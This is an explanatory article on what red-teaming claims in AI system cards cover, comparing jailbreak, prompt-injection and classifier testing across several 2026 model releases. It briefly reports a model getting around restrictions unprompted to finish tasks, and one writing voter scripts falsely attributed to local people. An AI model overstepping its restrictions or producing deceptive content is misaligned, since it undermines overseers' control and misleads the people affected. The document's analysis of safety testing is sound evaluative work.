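# What red-teaming claims in AI model release documents cover

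## What red-teaming is and what a system card says about it

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, a government institute or another AI model. They try to make the system do something its developer wants to prevent, such as writing working ransomware. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card), which reports the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. The card normally includes a claim that testers red-teamed the model. The strength of that claim depends on details that may be many pages apart or in other documents.

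Red-teaming has no single meaning. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, defined it broadly as organized testing to find an AI system's weak points, ranging from discriminatory outputs to unforeseen behavior. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites that definition and uses the term about as broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses it more narrowly, to mean stress-testing specific safeguards, and has a different name for asking experts to probe what a model can do.

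Both senses can appear in one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. In the biology chapter, "expert red teaming" means that specialists worked with a "helpful-only" version, without its training to refuse, to judge how much it could help a weapons program. In the cybersecurity chapter, red-teaming means trying to break the safeguards. Because the biology exercise measures the model's ability and the cybersecurity exercise measures its resistance to attack, a good result in one is no evidence about the other.

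### Tests that resemble red-teaming

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers often run it with safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. In one such test in the Fable 5 card, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model, did so in 8.8%. These results explain why Anthropic wanted strong safeguards for the public version, but they don't measure whether those safeguards work.

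Running the same kind of test with safeguards on is closer to red-teaming, but it still isn't red-teaming. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a benchmark of software exploitation. This tests whether the safeguards recognize an undisguised attack task, but an attacker would try to evade them. Anthropic's launch post for the model charts similar runs and notes that they involved no such attempts.

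Fixed benchmarks of harmful prompts also don't test what happens when someone rewords a request after a refusal, which is the first thing a determined person would do. For Fable 5, Anthropic ran single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The replies did not help with the harm 96.94% of the time through the programming interface (API) with no added instructions, and 98.51% of the time in the company's own chat product. The prompts stay the same whatever the model answers, which makes the score easy to repeat and to compare between models.

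Some tests fall in between. In one, Anthropic has an AI model play a user who follows a written plan over many turns. In another, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of prompting or operating a model that get past its safeguards) on Fable 5 and did not get it to comply with any harmful request. Testing known jailbreaks is useful, but it mainly shows that the developer has dealt with attacks that were already public.

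Alignment tests check whether the model misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. During internal pilot use, Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5 getting around restrictions, without being asked to, to finish tasks that users had given it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters for model safety (which includes challenging prompts), robustness (which includes jailbreaks) and alignment, so the chapter a number appears in is often the quickest clue to what kind of test produced it.

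### What the attackers are up against

The model is only one part of a deployed system. In a post on how to grade jailbreaks, Anthropic lists the layers around Fable 5 as access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls determine who can use which model. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate systems that monitor a conversation and can block a response.

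For cybersecurity, Fable 5's classifier system works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The two results together determine whether the request is blocked. If it is, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place on most interfaces. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin". Because of it, an attack can get past the classifiers and still not reach anything dangerous.

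In offline monitoring, staff and software search past traffic for patterns of misuse. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. A jailbreak that works in a test might therefore not allow sustained abuse if the company notices it and cuts off the user. Few pre-release tests can measure this effect of monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a comparable arrangement that combines model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

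Because the layers overlap, a test of the whole system can hide a weak layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received several variants of OpenAI's model with different layers removed. With the biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark. After learning of this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testers who saw only those would have missed the problem.

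A jailbreak also differs from a prompt injection in who attacks the model. The user carries out a jailbreak, but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, in which someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them when it reads the material for the user. The two attacks need different defenses and tests, so a result for one can't substitute for a result for the other. The Fable 5 card reports prompt injection results in its chapter on agents, where Mythos 5 got the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests. The card covers the search for cyber jailbreaks in another chapter.

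### How red-teaming entered release documents

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a model card, a short document stating the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The proposal was mainly about fairness and documentation rather than deliberate attacks. OpenAI began using outside red teamers for its major releases in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2.

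The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 brought red-teaming results to a wide audience. According to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, the card opened with a content warning and showed how an early version and the launch version answered the same prompts. The early version explained how to launder money and drafted threats of sexual violence. Nathan Labenz, one of the testers, compared it to a car without seat belts, which is dangerous but isn't the car that goes on the road. The most alarming outputs in the card thus came from a version the public never used, and the side-by-side answers were mainly evidence of how much OpenAI had changed the model before launch.

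Cards have grown since then. Sherwood News reported that the card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was about 10,000 words long and the one for Meta's Llama 3 about 3,000. The Fable 5 card is more than 300 pages long.

The November 2024 paper by Ahmad and colleagues is OpenAI's own account of how it organizes outside testing. OpenAI starts by choosing which experts to recruit, based on open questions about the model and a view of who might misuse it. It then chooses which version of the model the testers will see, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their findings into automated tests that it can run on later models.

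Every choice of which version to test involves a trade-off. Testing a model without safeguards shows early on what it can do, but not how the product will behave. Testing a pre-release model with all its safeguards comes closer, though it may still lack the policy enforcement and detection that come with real use. Only the released product has all of these protections, but by then the public is already using it. The paper also notes that findings go out of date as the system changes, and that as models improve, it takes more effort to break them and more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

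Ahmad and colleagues write that developers "might choose to disclose the scope, assumptions, and criteria of testing". They suggest disclosing which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list is sensible, but it is optional and omits some things a reader would want to know: how long the testers tried, what tools they had, what counted as a success, and whether the developer fixed what they found.

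### What the claims now support

Those omissions matter more than they did in 2024, because developers now use red-teaming results to help decide whether to put a model on general sale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights. Anthropic judged that safeguards made Fable 5, but not Mythos 5, suitable for public release, and its system card describes testing the robustness of those safeguards as essential to that judgment. Anthropic gave a similar reason in November for releasing Fable 5.2. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users.

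Developers make these decisions under frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework set out levels of dangerous capability, and the company uses outside testers' findings in its risk assessments and launch decisions. Anthropic treated the model as able to give significant help with known biological and chemical weapons, but called the remaining risk low because of its protections, which include classifiers and a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for successful attacks). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers safeguards and threat modeling as well as capabilities. Both companies are reporting results on models they want to release, which is a good reason to look for the details, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

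### Reading one claim

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government restricted access to it over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defended the model's testing. One sentence begins, "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". A reader needs answers to six questions to interpret those words.

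1. Which version did the testers attack? The statement speaks of Fable 5. By the system card's account, though, the public bug bounty, with about 100,000 attempts, ran against Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards.

2. Which harms did they pursue, and by what routes? The sentence goes on to define a universal jailbreak by the range of cyber capabilities it unblocks. It therefore says nothing about biology or chemistry, for which Fable 5 has other classifiers, and nothing about prompt injection.

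3. Who were they, and what access did they have? Anthropic names the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests models), private organizations and its own teams. Their means differed. Bounty participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's in-house automated attacker could.

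4. What counted as success? A universal jailbreak, in the card's terms, unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Testers can find a good deal less than that and leave the sentence true. Within a few hours UK AISI had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about cyberattacks, and the launch post acknowledged that the institute had made progress toward a universal one.

5. How hard did they try? The statement gives "thousands of hours in total", without a breakdown. UK AISI's published findings came from those first hours and about two further days, and its testing was still under way at launch. Hence the "yet".

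6. What did the developer fix, and when? The statement does not say which weaknesses Anthropic closed before release. Later that month the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique behind the government's order in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on July 1. The sentence from June 12 describes the safeguards as they stood before that change.

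## Which version was tested and what changed before release

Red-teaming results for a new model can come from tests of different systems. Some testers attack the bare model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests but has no classifiers around it. Others attack the model with all the safeguards that customers will meet. Some get an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before work on it finished, and some get a different model that stands in for the new one. Developers usually disclose which of these they used, but they tend to do so in the description of the method rather than in the summary at the front of the card.

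OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the bare model, the classifiers and the whole system. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI released broadly on July 9, 2026. The "Jailbreaks" section on page 11 describes a test in which attackers could probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. Sol, the flagship, resisted these attacks about as well as GPT-5.5. But OpenAI ran the test "without the full set of safeguards we use in production", so it measures only how well the model itself refuses.

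Testing a model without its classifiers makes the product look easier to break than it is, since a real attacker would have to get past those too. The score measures only the model's own behavior, and the other safeguards may be changing in the opposite direction. On severe biology prompts, for example, Sol on its own responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (95.8%). But OpenAI had also given Sol a new kind of classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and it described the safeguards as a whole as its most robust so far.

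OpenAI tested its monitoring system separately on a set of difficult examples. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The examples came from real traffic, internal investigations and synthetic data, and nobody adjusted them in response to what the system blocked.

The results for the whole system come more than 60 pages after the section on jailbreaks. OpenAI used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks and ran the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0%, and after further fixes it was 0%. Only the 0% figure describes something close to what customers got, and it covers one attack on one model in the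 family. Luna doesn't have the classifiers that read internal activity, so a result for Sol may not hold for Luna.

Even the launch version can come in several configurations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is stricter with accounts that the company considers risky and more permissive with vetted security professionals in a program called Daybreak. OpenAI reports that, without any jailbreak, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code showing that an attacker could use a software flaw) with standard access and 92% with the professionals' access. A jailbreak test of the standard configuration therefore can't show what someone could do with a professional's stolen account, which is one of the threats OpenAI lists for Astra.

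Anthropic's September 1 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations together, as the Fable 5 card does, so readers have to check which one each result applies to.

### When another model stands in

Much of the outside testing for Fable 5, including the public bug bounty, used Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. Using a stand-in lets outsiders start before the new model is ready and means the developer doesn't have to give a more dangerous model to a large group of strangers, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

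Opus 4.8, the substitute, is much weaker than Fable 5 at exploit development, so someone who gets past its safeguards gets less help than Fable 5 could give. If testers judge an attack by how far it gets with a real task, they may dismiss a weakness that would matter a good deal on Fable 5, and so overestimate the safeguards.

Refusal training could bias the result either way. The newer model may have learned to refuse tricks that still work on the older one, or it may follow a disguised request that the older one would have misunderstood.

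The classifiers may not be equivalent either. The probe in Fable 5's cyber safeguards depends on the model's internal activity, which differs between models. For that reason, OpenAI trains and tunes its own detectors of this kind separately for each model. If Anthropic's probes also need this, the bounty participants tested a different detector from the one used for Fable 5.

A successful jailbreak of a stand-in model is therefore more informative than a failed one. If a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on Opus 4.8, Anthropic has good reason to try it on Fable 5 at once. But if every attempt fails, someone might still have gotten past the safeguards on Fable 5.

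Opus 4.8 answers most of the requests that Fable 5's cyber classifiers block, in its place. Anthropic reports that this is why Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations. A tester who gets an answer about hacking from Fable 5 therefore has to check which model wrote it.

Developers also reuse safeguards from earlier models. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed Astra, OpenAI used the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card. The red-teaming in that card is relevant to the newer models, but the testers attacked those safeguards on older ones.

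### Find, fix and retest

In much of the testing before release, testers find a weakness, the developer fixes it, and the testers try again. OpenAI described one such cycle from 2025, when UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks in the company's biosecurity safeguards. From May to August, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, UK AISI attacked prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

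Red-teaming a model in rounds, with fixes in between, is a good way to improve safeguards, but it makes them harder to measure because the model keeps changing. Most of the successful attacks were on versions that had been replaced by release day, and only the last round is direct evidence about the released product. Results from an early checkpoint usually make the product look worse than it will be, since the developer still has time to fix the weaknesses, though later work can also introduce new ones.

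SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark of requests for help getting DNA orders past synthesis companies' safety screening. With the biological classifiers off, OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1% until an update by OpenAI raised the rate to 100%. Before the update, the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping, which SecureBio thought could still be useful to someone with a harmful sequence. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6 and sent its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later.

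This is an unusually good retest claim because the outside organization that found the problem also checked the fix and published the dates and both figures. The retest is strong evidence that the model now refuses this kind of request when someone makes it openly. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests, or about other biological tasks where the model might also have stopped refusing.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays from the system card that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. He credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. A newer model may therefore be less robust than the one before it.

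Most claims about fixes are much shorter than SecureBio's. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes, "All findings from this testing were mitigated before launch." The sentence is in the section on four private red-teaming organizations, so "this testing" means only their work. OpenAI is claiming that it did something about every problem they reported, which is a real commitment.

The sentence doesn't specify what "mitigated" means. OpenAI might have blocked the exact prompts, defeated the whole technique, or only made the attack slower and less reliable. The sentence also doesn't establish that the firms retried their attacks on the final version, and it can't cover jailbreaks they didn't find.

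"Before launch" is also unclear without a date. The firms got access on June 3 and tested for more than a month. On June 26, at the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The firms were therefore still testing when the first outside users got the models, so the claim makes most sense if "launch" means the broad release on July 9.

The card's next section, on UK AISI, is worded more cautiously. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round so far. OpenAI reports that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that the institute reported, and that UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. A developer can block each reported jailbreak and still leave the underlying weakness that allows the next one. The institute's expectation is probably a better guide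 to what a skilled attacker would find in July than the list of completed fixes, because its testers had just broken the safeguards several times in a row.

UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, the previous model, and OpenAI changed them in response to the institute's findings. A configuration problem then kept UK AISI from verifying the final fix. The fix may have worked, but the independent evidence covers only an earlier version. A reader who sees only that UK AISI tested the safeguards and OpenAI then improved them could easily assume that the institute had confirmed the improvement. Configuration errors can also affect a developer's own results. For example, OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's published health scores after finding that it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

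### Old jailbreaks and new ones

Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak, it can keep the attack and try it on every later version. Software engineers call this regression testing, because it checks that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. It takes little effort, and AI safeguards clearly need it, because GPT-6.2 Astra did not refuse some requests that its predecessors had refused.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that the model had a 91.5% refusal rate on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card explains that OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts on the model without its safeguards. The prompts came from AI attackers that OpenAI had instructed to get past GPT models. The regression tests were separate and used known jailbreaks on the model together with its safeguards.

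OpenAI published results for five categories of prompts. The figures are the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

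The older models score so badly partly because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. If a developer tests a model on attacks designed to beat it, the model will score poorly. A newer model can then look much stronger on the same set, even if it has weaknesses those attacks don't target. OpenAI makes the same point about the low scores and adds that they don't represent performance on real traffic.

The biology figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the prompts can affect the results. In its own system card, the bare model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts. Here it refused 10.3% of the prompts in a category with the same label. The two tests used different prompts and somewhat different scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and neither is a general rate of how often Sol refuses dangerous biology requests.

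Some of Astra's improvement is surely real. The confidence intervals for the cyber scores are far apart (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol), so chance doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI also took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. This makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognizing one attacker's style, although the table combines the two halves into one score. In a separate test, attackers that could adapt over several turns and were quite different from those used in training also had less success against Astra than against earlier models.

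The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about prompts like those in the set. They don't account for the chance that someone invents a different kind of attack, which attackers will try to do once the known ones stop working.

OpenAI tried its historical jailbreaks on Astra with the safeguards in place and found "no material regressions". On ExploitBench, neither the cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports nor systematic variations on established attacks produced exploits that met the benchmark's standard. OpenAI's automated attackers then searched for new techniques and found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued to test them.

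So Astra passed the regression test on old attacks, and even on variations of them, while it was still vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI's shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions the regression testing and describes the new rounds of automated red-teaming as a way "to validate our improvements". Only the full card reports that those rounds found more jailbreaks. On September 1, OpenAI was still describing the new wave of red-teaming as under way, and it released Astra two days later, on September 3.

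Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming in the new search was done with access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which made the jailbreaks easier to find than they would have been for an outside attacker. Still, the result is a good reason to read "we retested all known jailbreaks" as evidence that the developer keeps its fixes working. Retesting gives little idea of how many unknown jailbreaks are left.

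### After release

The safeguards described in a card may change soon after release. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of its launch, and by November it had released two successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI continued red-teaming both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra after release and kept a rapid-response team for new jailbreaks. These changes mostly make a product safer than its card suggests, but they can also make it less safe, for instance when a developer loosens a classifier that blocks too much legitimate work.

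Developers can update a model without renaming it. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, with a refusal rate of 87.5% on the cyber jailbreak set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers updated versions and has its own jailbreak section. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of these documents, lists another Luna update dated October 29. Anyone quoting a jailbreak score for GPT-6 Luna therefore also needs to give the date of the card.

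OpenAI also warns that when it compares a new model with an older one, the older model's scores may come from a later version than the one it launched. So the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol may not describe the version customers first used in July.

The cards also change after publication. By September 29, the web version of the Astra card had a log with six entries, covering corrected health scores, rewritten passages on alignment and new appendices. The OpenAI PDF dated September 3 is the safer source for the original text. None of the log's entries records a change to the jailbreak safeguards, so readers can't tell from the log whether the safeguards that testers attacked before launch are still in use.

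## Which harms and attack surfaces are in scope

A developer decides what red-teamers will look for before testing starts, usually in three steps. It first draws up a threat model, which describes who might use the system to do harm and how. Based on that model, it writes a policy listing the kinds of request the system should refuse. Finally, it gives testers tasks taken from the policy and asks them to get the system to do those tasks. If a harm is left out at any step, testers who work only from the tasks won't report on it.

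In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's cyber threat model prioritizes three scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. The policy prohibits malicious work and some dangerous security research. To measure its best universal jailbreak, OpenAI used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. That ability would help someone planning any of the three attacks, so the choice is reasonable, but it covers only one part of such an attack. For example, CyberGym doesn't test whether the jailbroken model could help someone move through a bank's network unnoticed.

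For biology, OpenAI worked with outside experts on a stage-by-stage account of how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and it tests its safeguards against that example in depth. It has also written four scenarios about novel threats, which led to six new test tasks. In early results, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used in those tasks. OpenAI showed the scenarios to a few trusted outsiders but hasn't published them because they could help an attacker. That is a good reason, but it means other readers can't judge what the 93.5% covers.

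Anthropic built its cyber tasks for Fable 5 around exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if a tester failed, the cause would be the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. The set therefore probably contains few of the tasks that worried Anthropic most, those that only a model as strong as Fable 5 could do.

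### Anthropic's scope for cybersecurity

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data to an attacker's devices | Block |
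| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one machine to another inside a network | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited activities are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, though some have legitimate uses. For instance, security staff regularly practice evading detection software, but Anthropic blocks assistance with this because evasion can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

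High-risk dual use is the everyday work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier usually can't check either. Anthropic plans to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

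Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It considers finding the rest low-risk, since defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. This boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. It must also be hard to apply, because the classifier has to judge how difficult a vulnerability is to find before anyone has found it.

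Several activities are outside the scope of these classifiers altogether:

- fraud and scams, including social engineering that involves no malware
- cheating in games
- solving captchas and scraping websites
- general financial and cryptocurrency crime, including stealing from wallets

Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful. It also excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which the company publishes anyway.

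These exclusions affect how to interpret a reported jailbreak. A phishing email that installs malware is in the prohibited category, while a similar email meant to persuade the victim to send money is out of scope. If a tester gets Fable 5 to write the second kind, the output may violate another of Anthropic's rules, but the cyber classifiers haven't failed.

The list describes how Anthropic intended the classifiers to behave when it published the post, and the company expects to revise it. It is a good guide for interpreting jailbreaks reported later in the summer, but the testers who attacked Fable 5 before its June launch may have worked from different boundaries.

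### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that the classifiers would turn away more legitimate users so that they would miss fewer dangerous requests.

The margin makes the word "jailbreak" less informative. Anthropic calls an attack a minor jailbreak if it gets no further than the margin, and it classified the Amazon researchers' June 2026 finding as minor. A more serious jailbreak gets past the margin to one specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

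This distinction is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic applies it. The company has published examples and a diagram of the margin but not the exact line, and a single request can be hard to classify. Anthropic reports that ALICE, one of the firms that attacked the safeguards, couldn't complete any of its assigned tasks but found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. A reader who hears that a jailbreak "only reached the margin" should ask what the model produced.

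Developers can also change how much their safeguards block after launch. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did this so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, cutting the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

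Anthropic checked that the new August classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement gives no results from attacks on the classifier. The old June classifier was probably hard to get past partly because it blocked nearly everything that looked like biology, so an attacker had to hide the subject. With the new one, an attacker might only have to make a dangerous question look like a medical one. Anthropic may have tested for this, but failed attacks on the June classifier would be weak evidence that the August one is hard to get past.

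### Where OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 allows much dual-use cyber work, including education, debugging, automated security operations inside a company, and human-led vulnerability research. It prohibits malicious work, such as developing and indiscriminately deploying advanced malware. It also prohibits some high-risk research, such as having the model search for vulnerabilities on its own for a long time or chain exploits against someone else's live system.

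Both companies block malware, but they set different limits on dual-use work. Anthropic's limits for Fable 5 depend mostly on the kind of task, and writing exploits is blocked. OpenAI's depend more on scale and autonomy. If a user got each model to help write one exploit for a test system, this would breach Fable 5's intended limits but might be permitted on GPT-5.6, as long as a person was leading the work. The claim "no successful jailbreaks" could therefore mean different things in the two models' cards.

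OpenAI estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The company let users who were blocked in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex easily retry on a less capable model.

The biology policies are more similar. OpenAI restricts help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing a toxin, or scaling up a restricted process. Vetted research organizations can apply for more help. Without the classifiers, Sol responded safely to 91.1% of OpenAI's dual-use biology prompts, compared with 92.6% for GPT-5.5. It also answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that refuses less can be both more useful and slightly less safe, so a refusal score is more informative when the card also reports how often the model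 refuses harmless requests.

### What the two cards report

The table below covers five kinds of harm and seven attack surfaces (the routes by which someone can attack a system). "People" means human testers could change their approach as they went, often with automated help. "AI" means an automated attacker or simulated user changed its approach in the same way. Both count as adaptive testing. "Fixed" means the developer used a set list of prompts or scenarios, and a dash means the card reports none of these tests for that harm. Where a card reports several kinds of test, the table shows the most demanding one.

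| Harm | Card | Single-turn chat | Multi-turn chat | Agentic tool use | Prompt injection | Images | Languages | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Fable 5 | People | People | People | – | – | – | – |
| Cyber | GPT-5.6 | People | People | People | – | – | – | – |
| Biology and chemistry | Fable 5 | – | AI | – | – | – | – | – |
| Biology and chemistry | GPT-5.6 | People | People | – | – | – | – | – |
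| Child safety | Fable 5 | Fixed | AI | – | – | – | Fixed | – |
| Child safety | GPT-5.6 | Fixed | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Self-harm | Fable 5 | Fixed | AI | – | – | – | Fixed | – |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.6 | Fixed | AI | – | – | Fixed | – | – |
| Influence operations | Fable 5 | Fixed | AI | Fixed | – | – | – | – |
| Influence operations | GPT-5.6 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Other harms, or no breakdown | Fable 5 | Fixed | AI | Fixed | AI | – | Fixed | – |
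| Other harms, or no breakdown | GPT-5.6 | Fixed | AI | – | Fixed | Fixed | – | – |

Some cells in the table required a judgment. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its private testers used one message or several on the shorter tasks, so their work appears under both single-turn and multi-turn chat. The table counts a single reply to a fixed conversation as single-turn. Fable 5's single-turn result for influence operations comes from prompts about elections. The table excludes tests of what a model can do with its safeguards removed, unless the card also reports how the normal model responded.

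Human red-teamers concentrated on cybersecurity and, at OpenAI, also on biology. For child safety, self-harm and influence operations, the cards report only tests with fixed prompts and simulated users.

A model can look much safer on fixed prompts than in a long conversation. In Anthropic's self-harm tests through the API, Fable 5 responded safely to 99.34% of single requests that might indicate risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of the many-turn conversations in which an AI model played the user. The second test is stricter, since one bad reply can fail a whole conversation, and its margin of error is 14 points. Even so, the first figure alone gives little idea of the problem. The gap was smaller for child safety, at 100% for single requests and 88% for conversations.

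The Fable 5 card has no section on attacks against the biology classifiers, although it has one for cyber and Anthropic considers misuse of biology potentially catastrophic. The card does report a broader audit in which an AI investigator tried to get help with misuse, including biological and chemical weapons. The audit included about 440 investigations of Fable 5 with its classifiers on, each limited to 50 actions. Fable 5 seemed less susceptible to misuse than Anthropic's other recent models. This is encouraging, but the audit was a much lighter test than the one the cyber safeguards got. The very broad block on biology at launch may partly explain the lighter testing.

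For influence operations, Anthropic gave the model two openly harmful assignments on simulated social media platforms: discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting, and inflaming divisions within a country. A version of Mythos 5 with reduced safety training met 67.1% of the success criteria in the first and 46.8% in the second. Models with their normal training refused almost immediately. That is a good result against someone who states their plan, but a more careful person would ask for one piece at a time. In a simulated conversation like this, Mythos 5 identified the combined purpose of the earlier requests and declined the later ones. It did worse in another trial, where it wrote voter outreach scripts that falsely appeared to come from local people.

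The last three columns are nearly empty. Anthropic reports results in seven languages, but only for fixed prompts. OpenAI used fixed material to test combinations of text and images about hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. Neither card reports a cyber or biology attack that used images or a less common language, though a dash doesn't rule out that testers tried both. Neither reports attacks through fine-tuning, which matters most when customers can retrain a model or download its weights.

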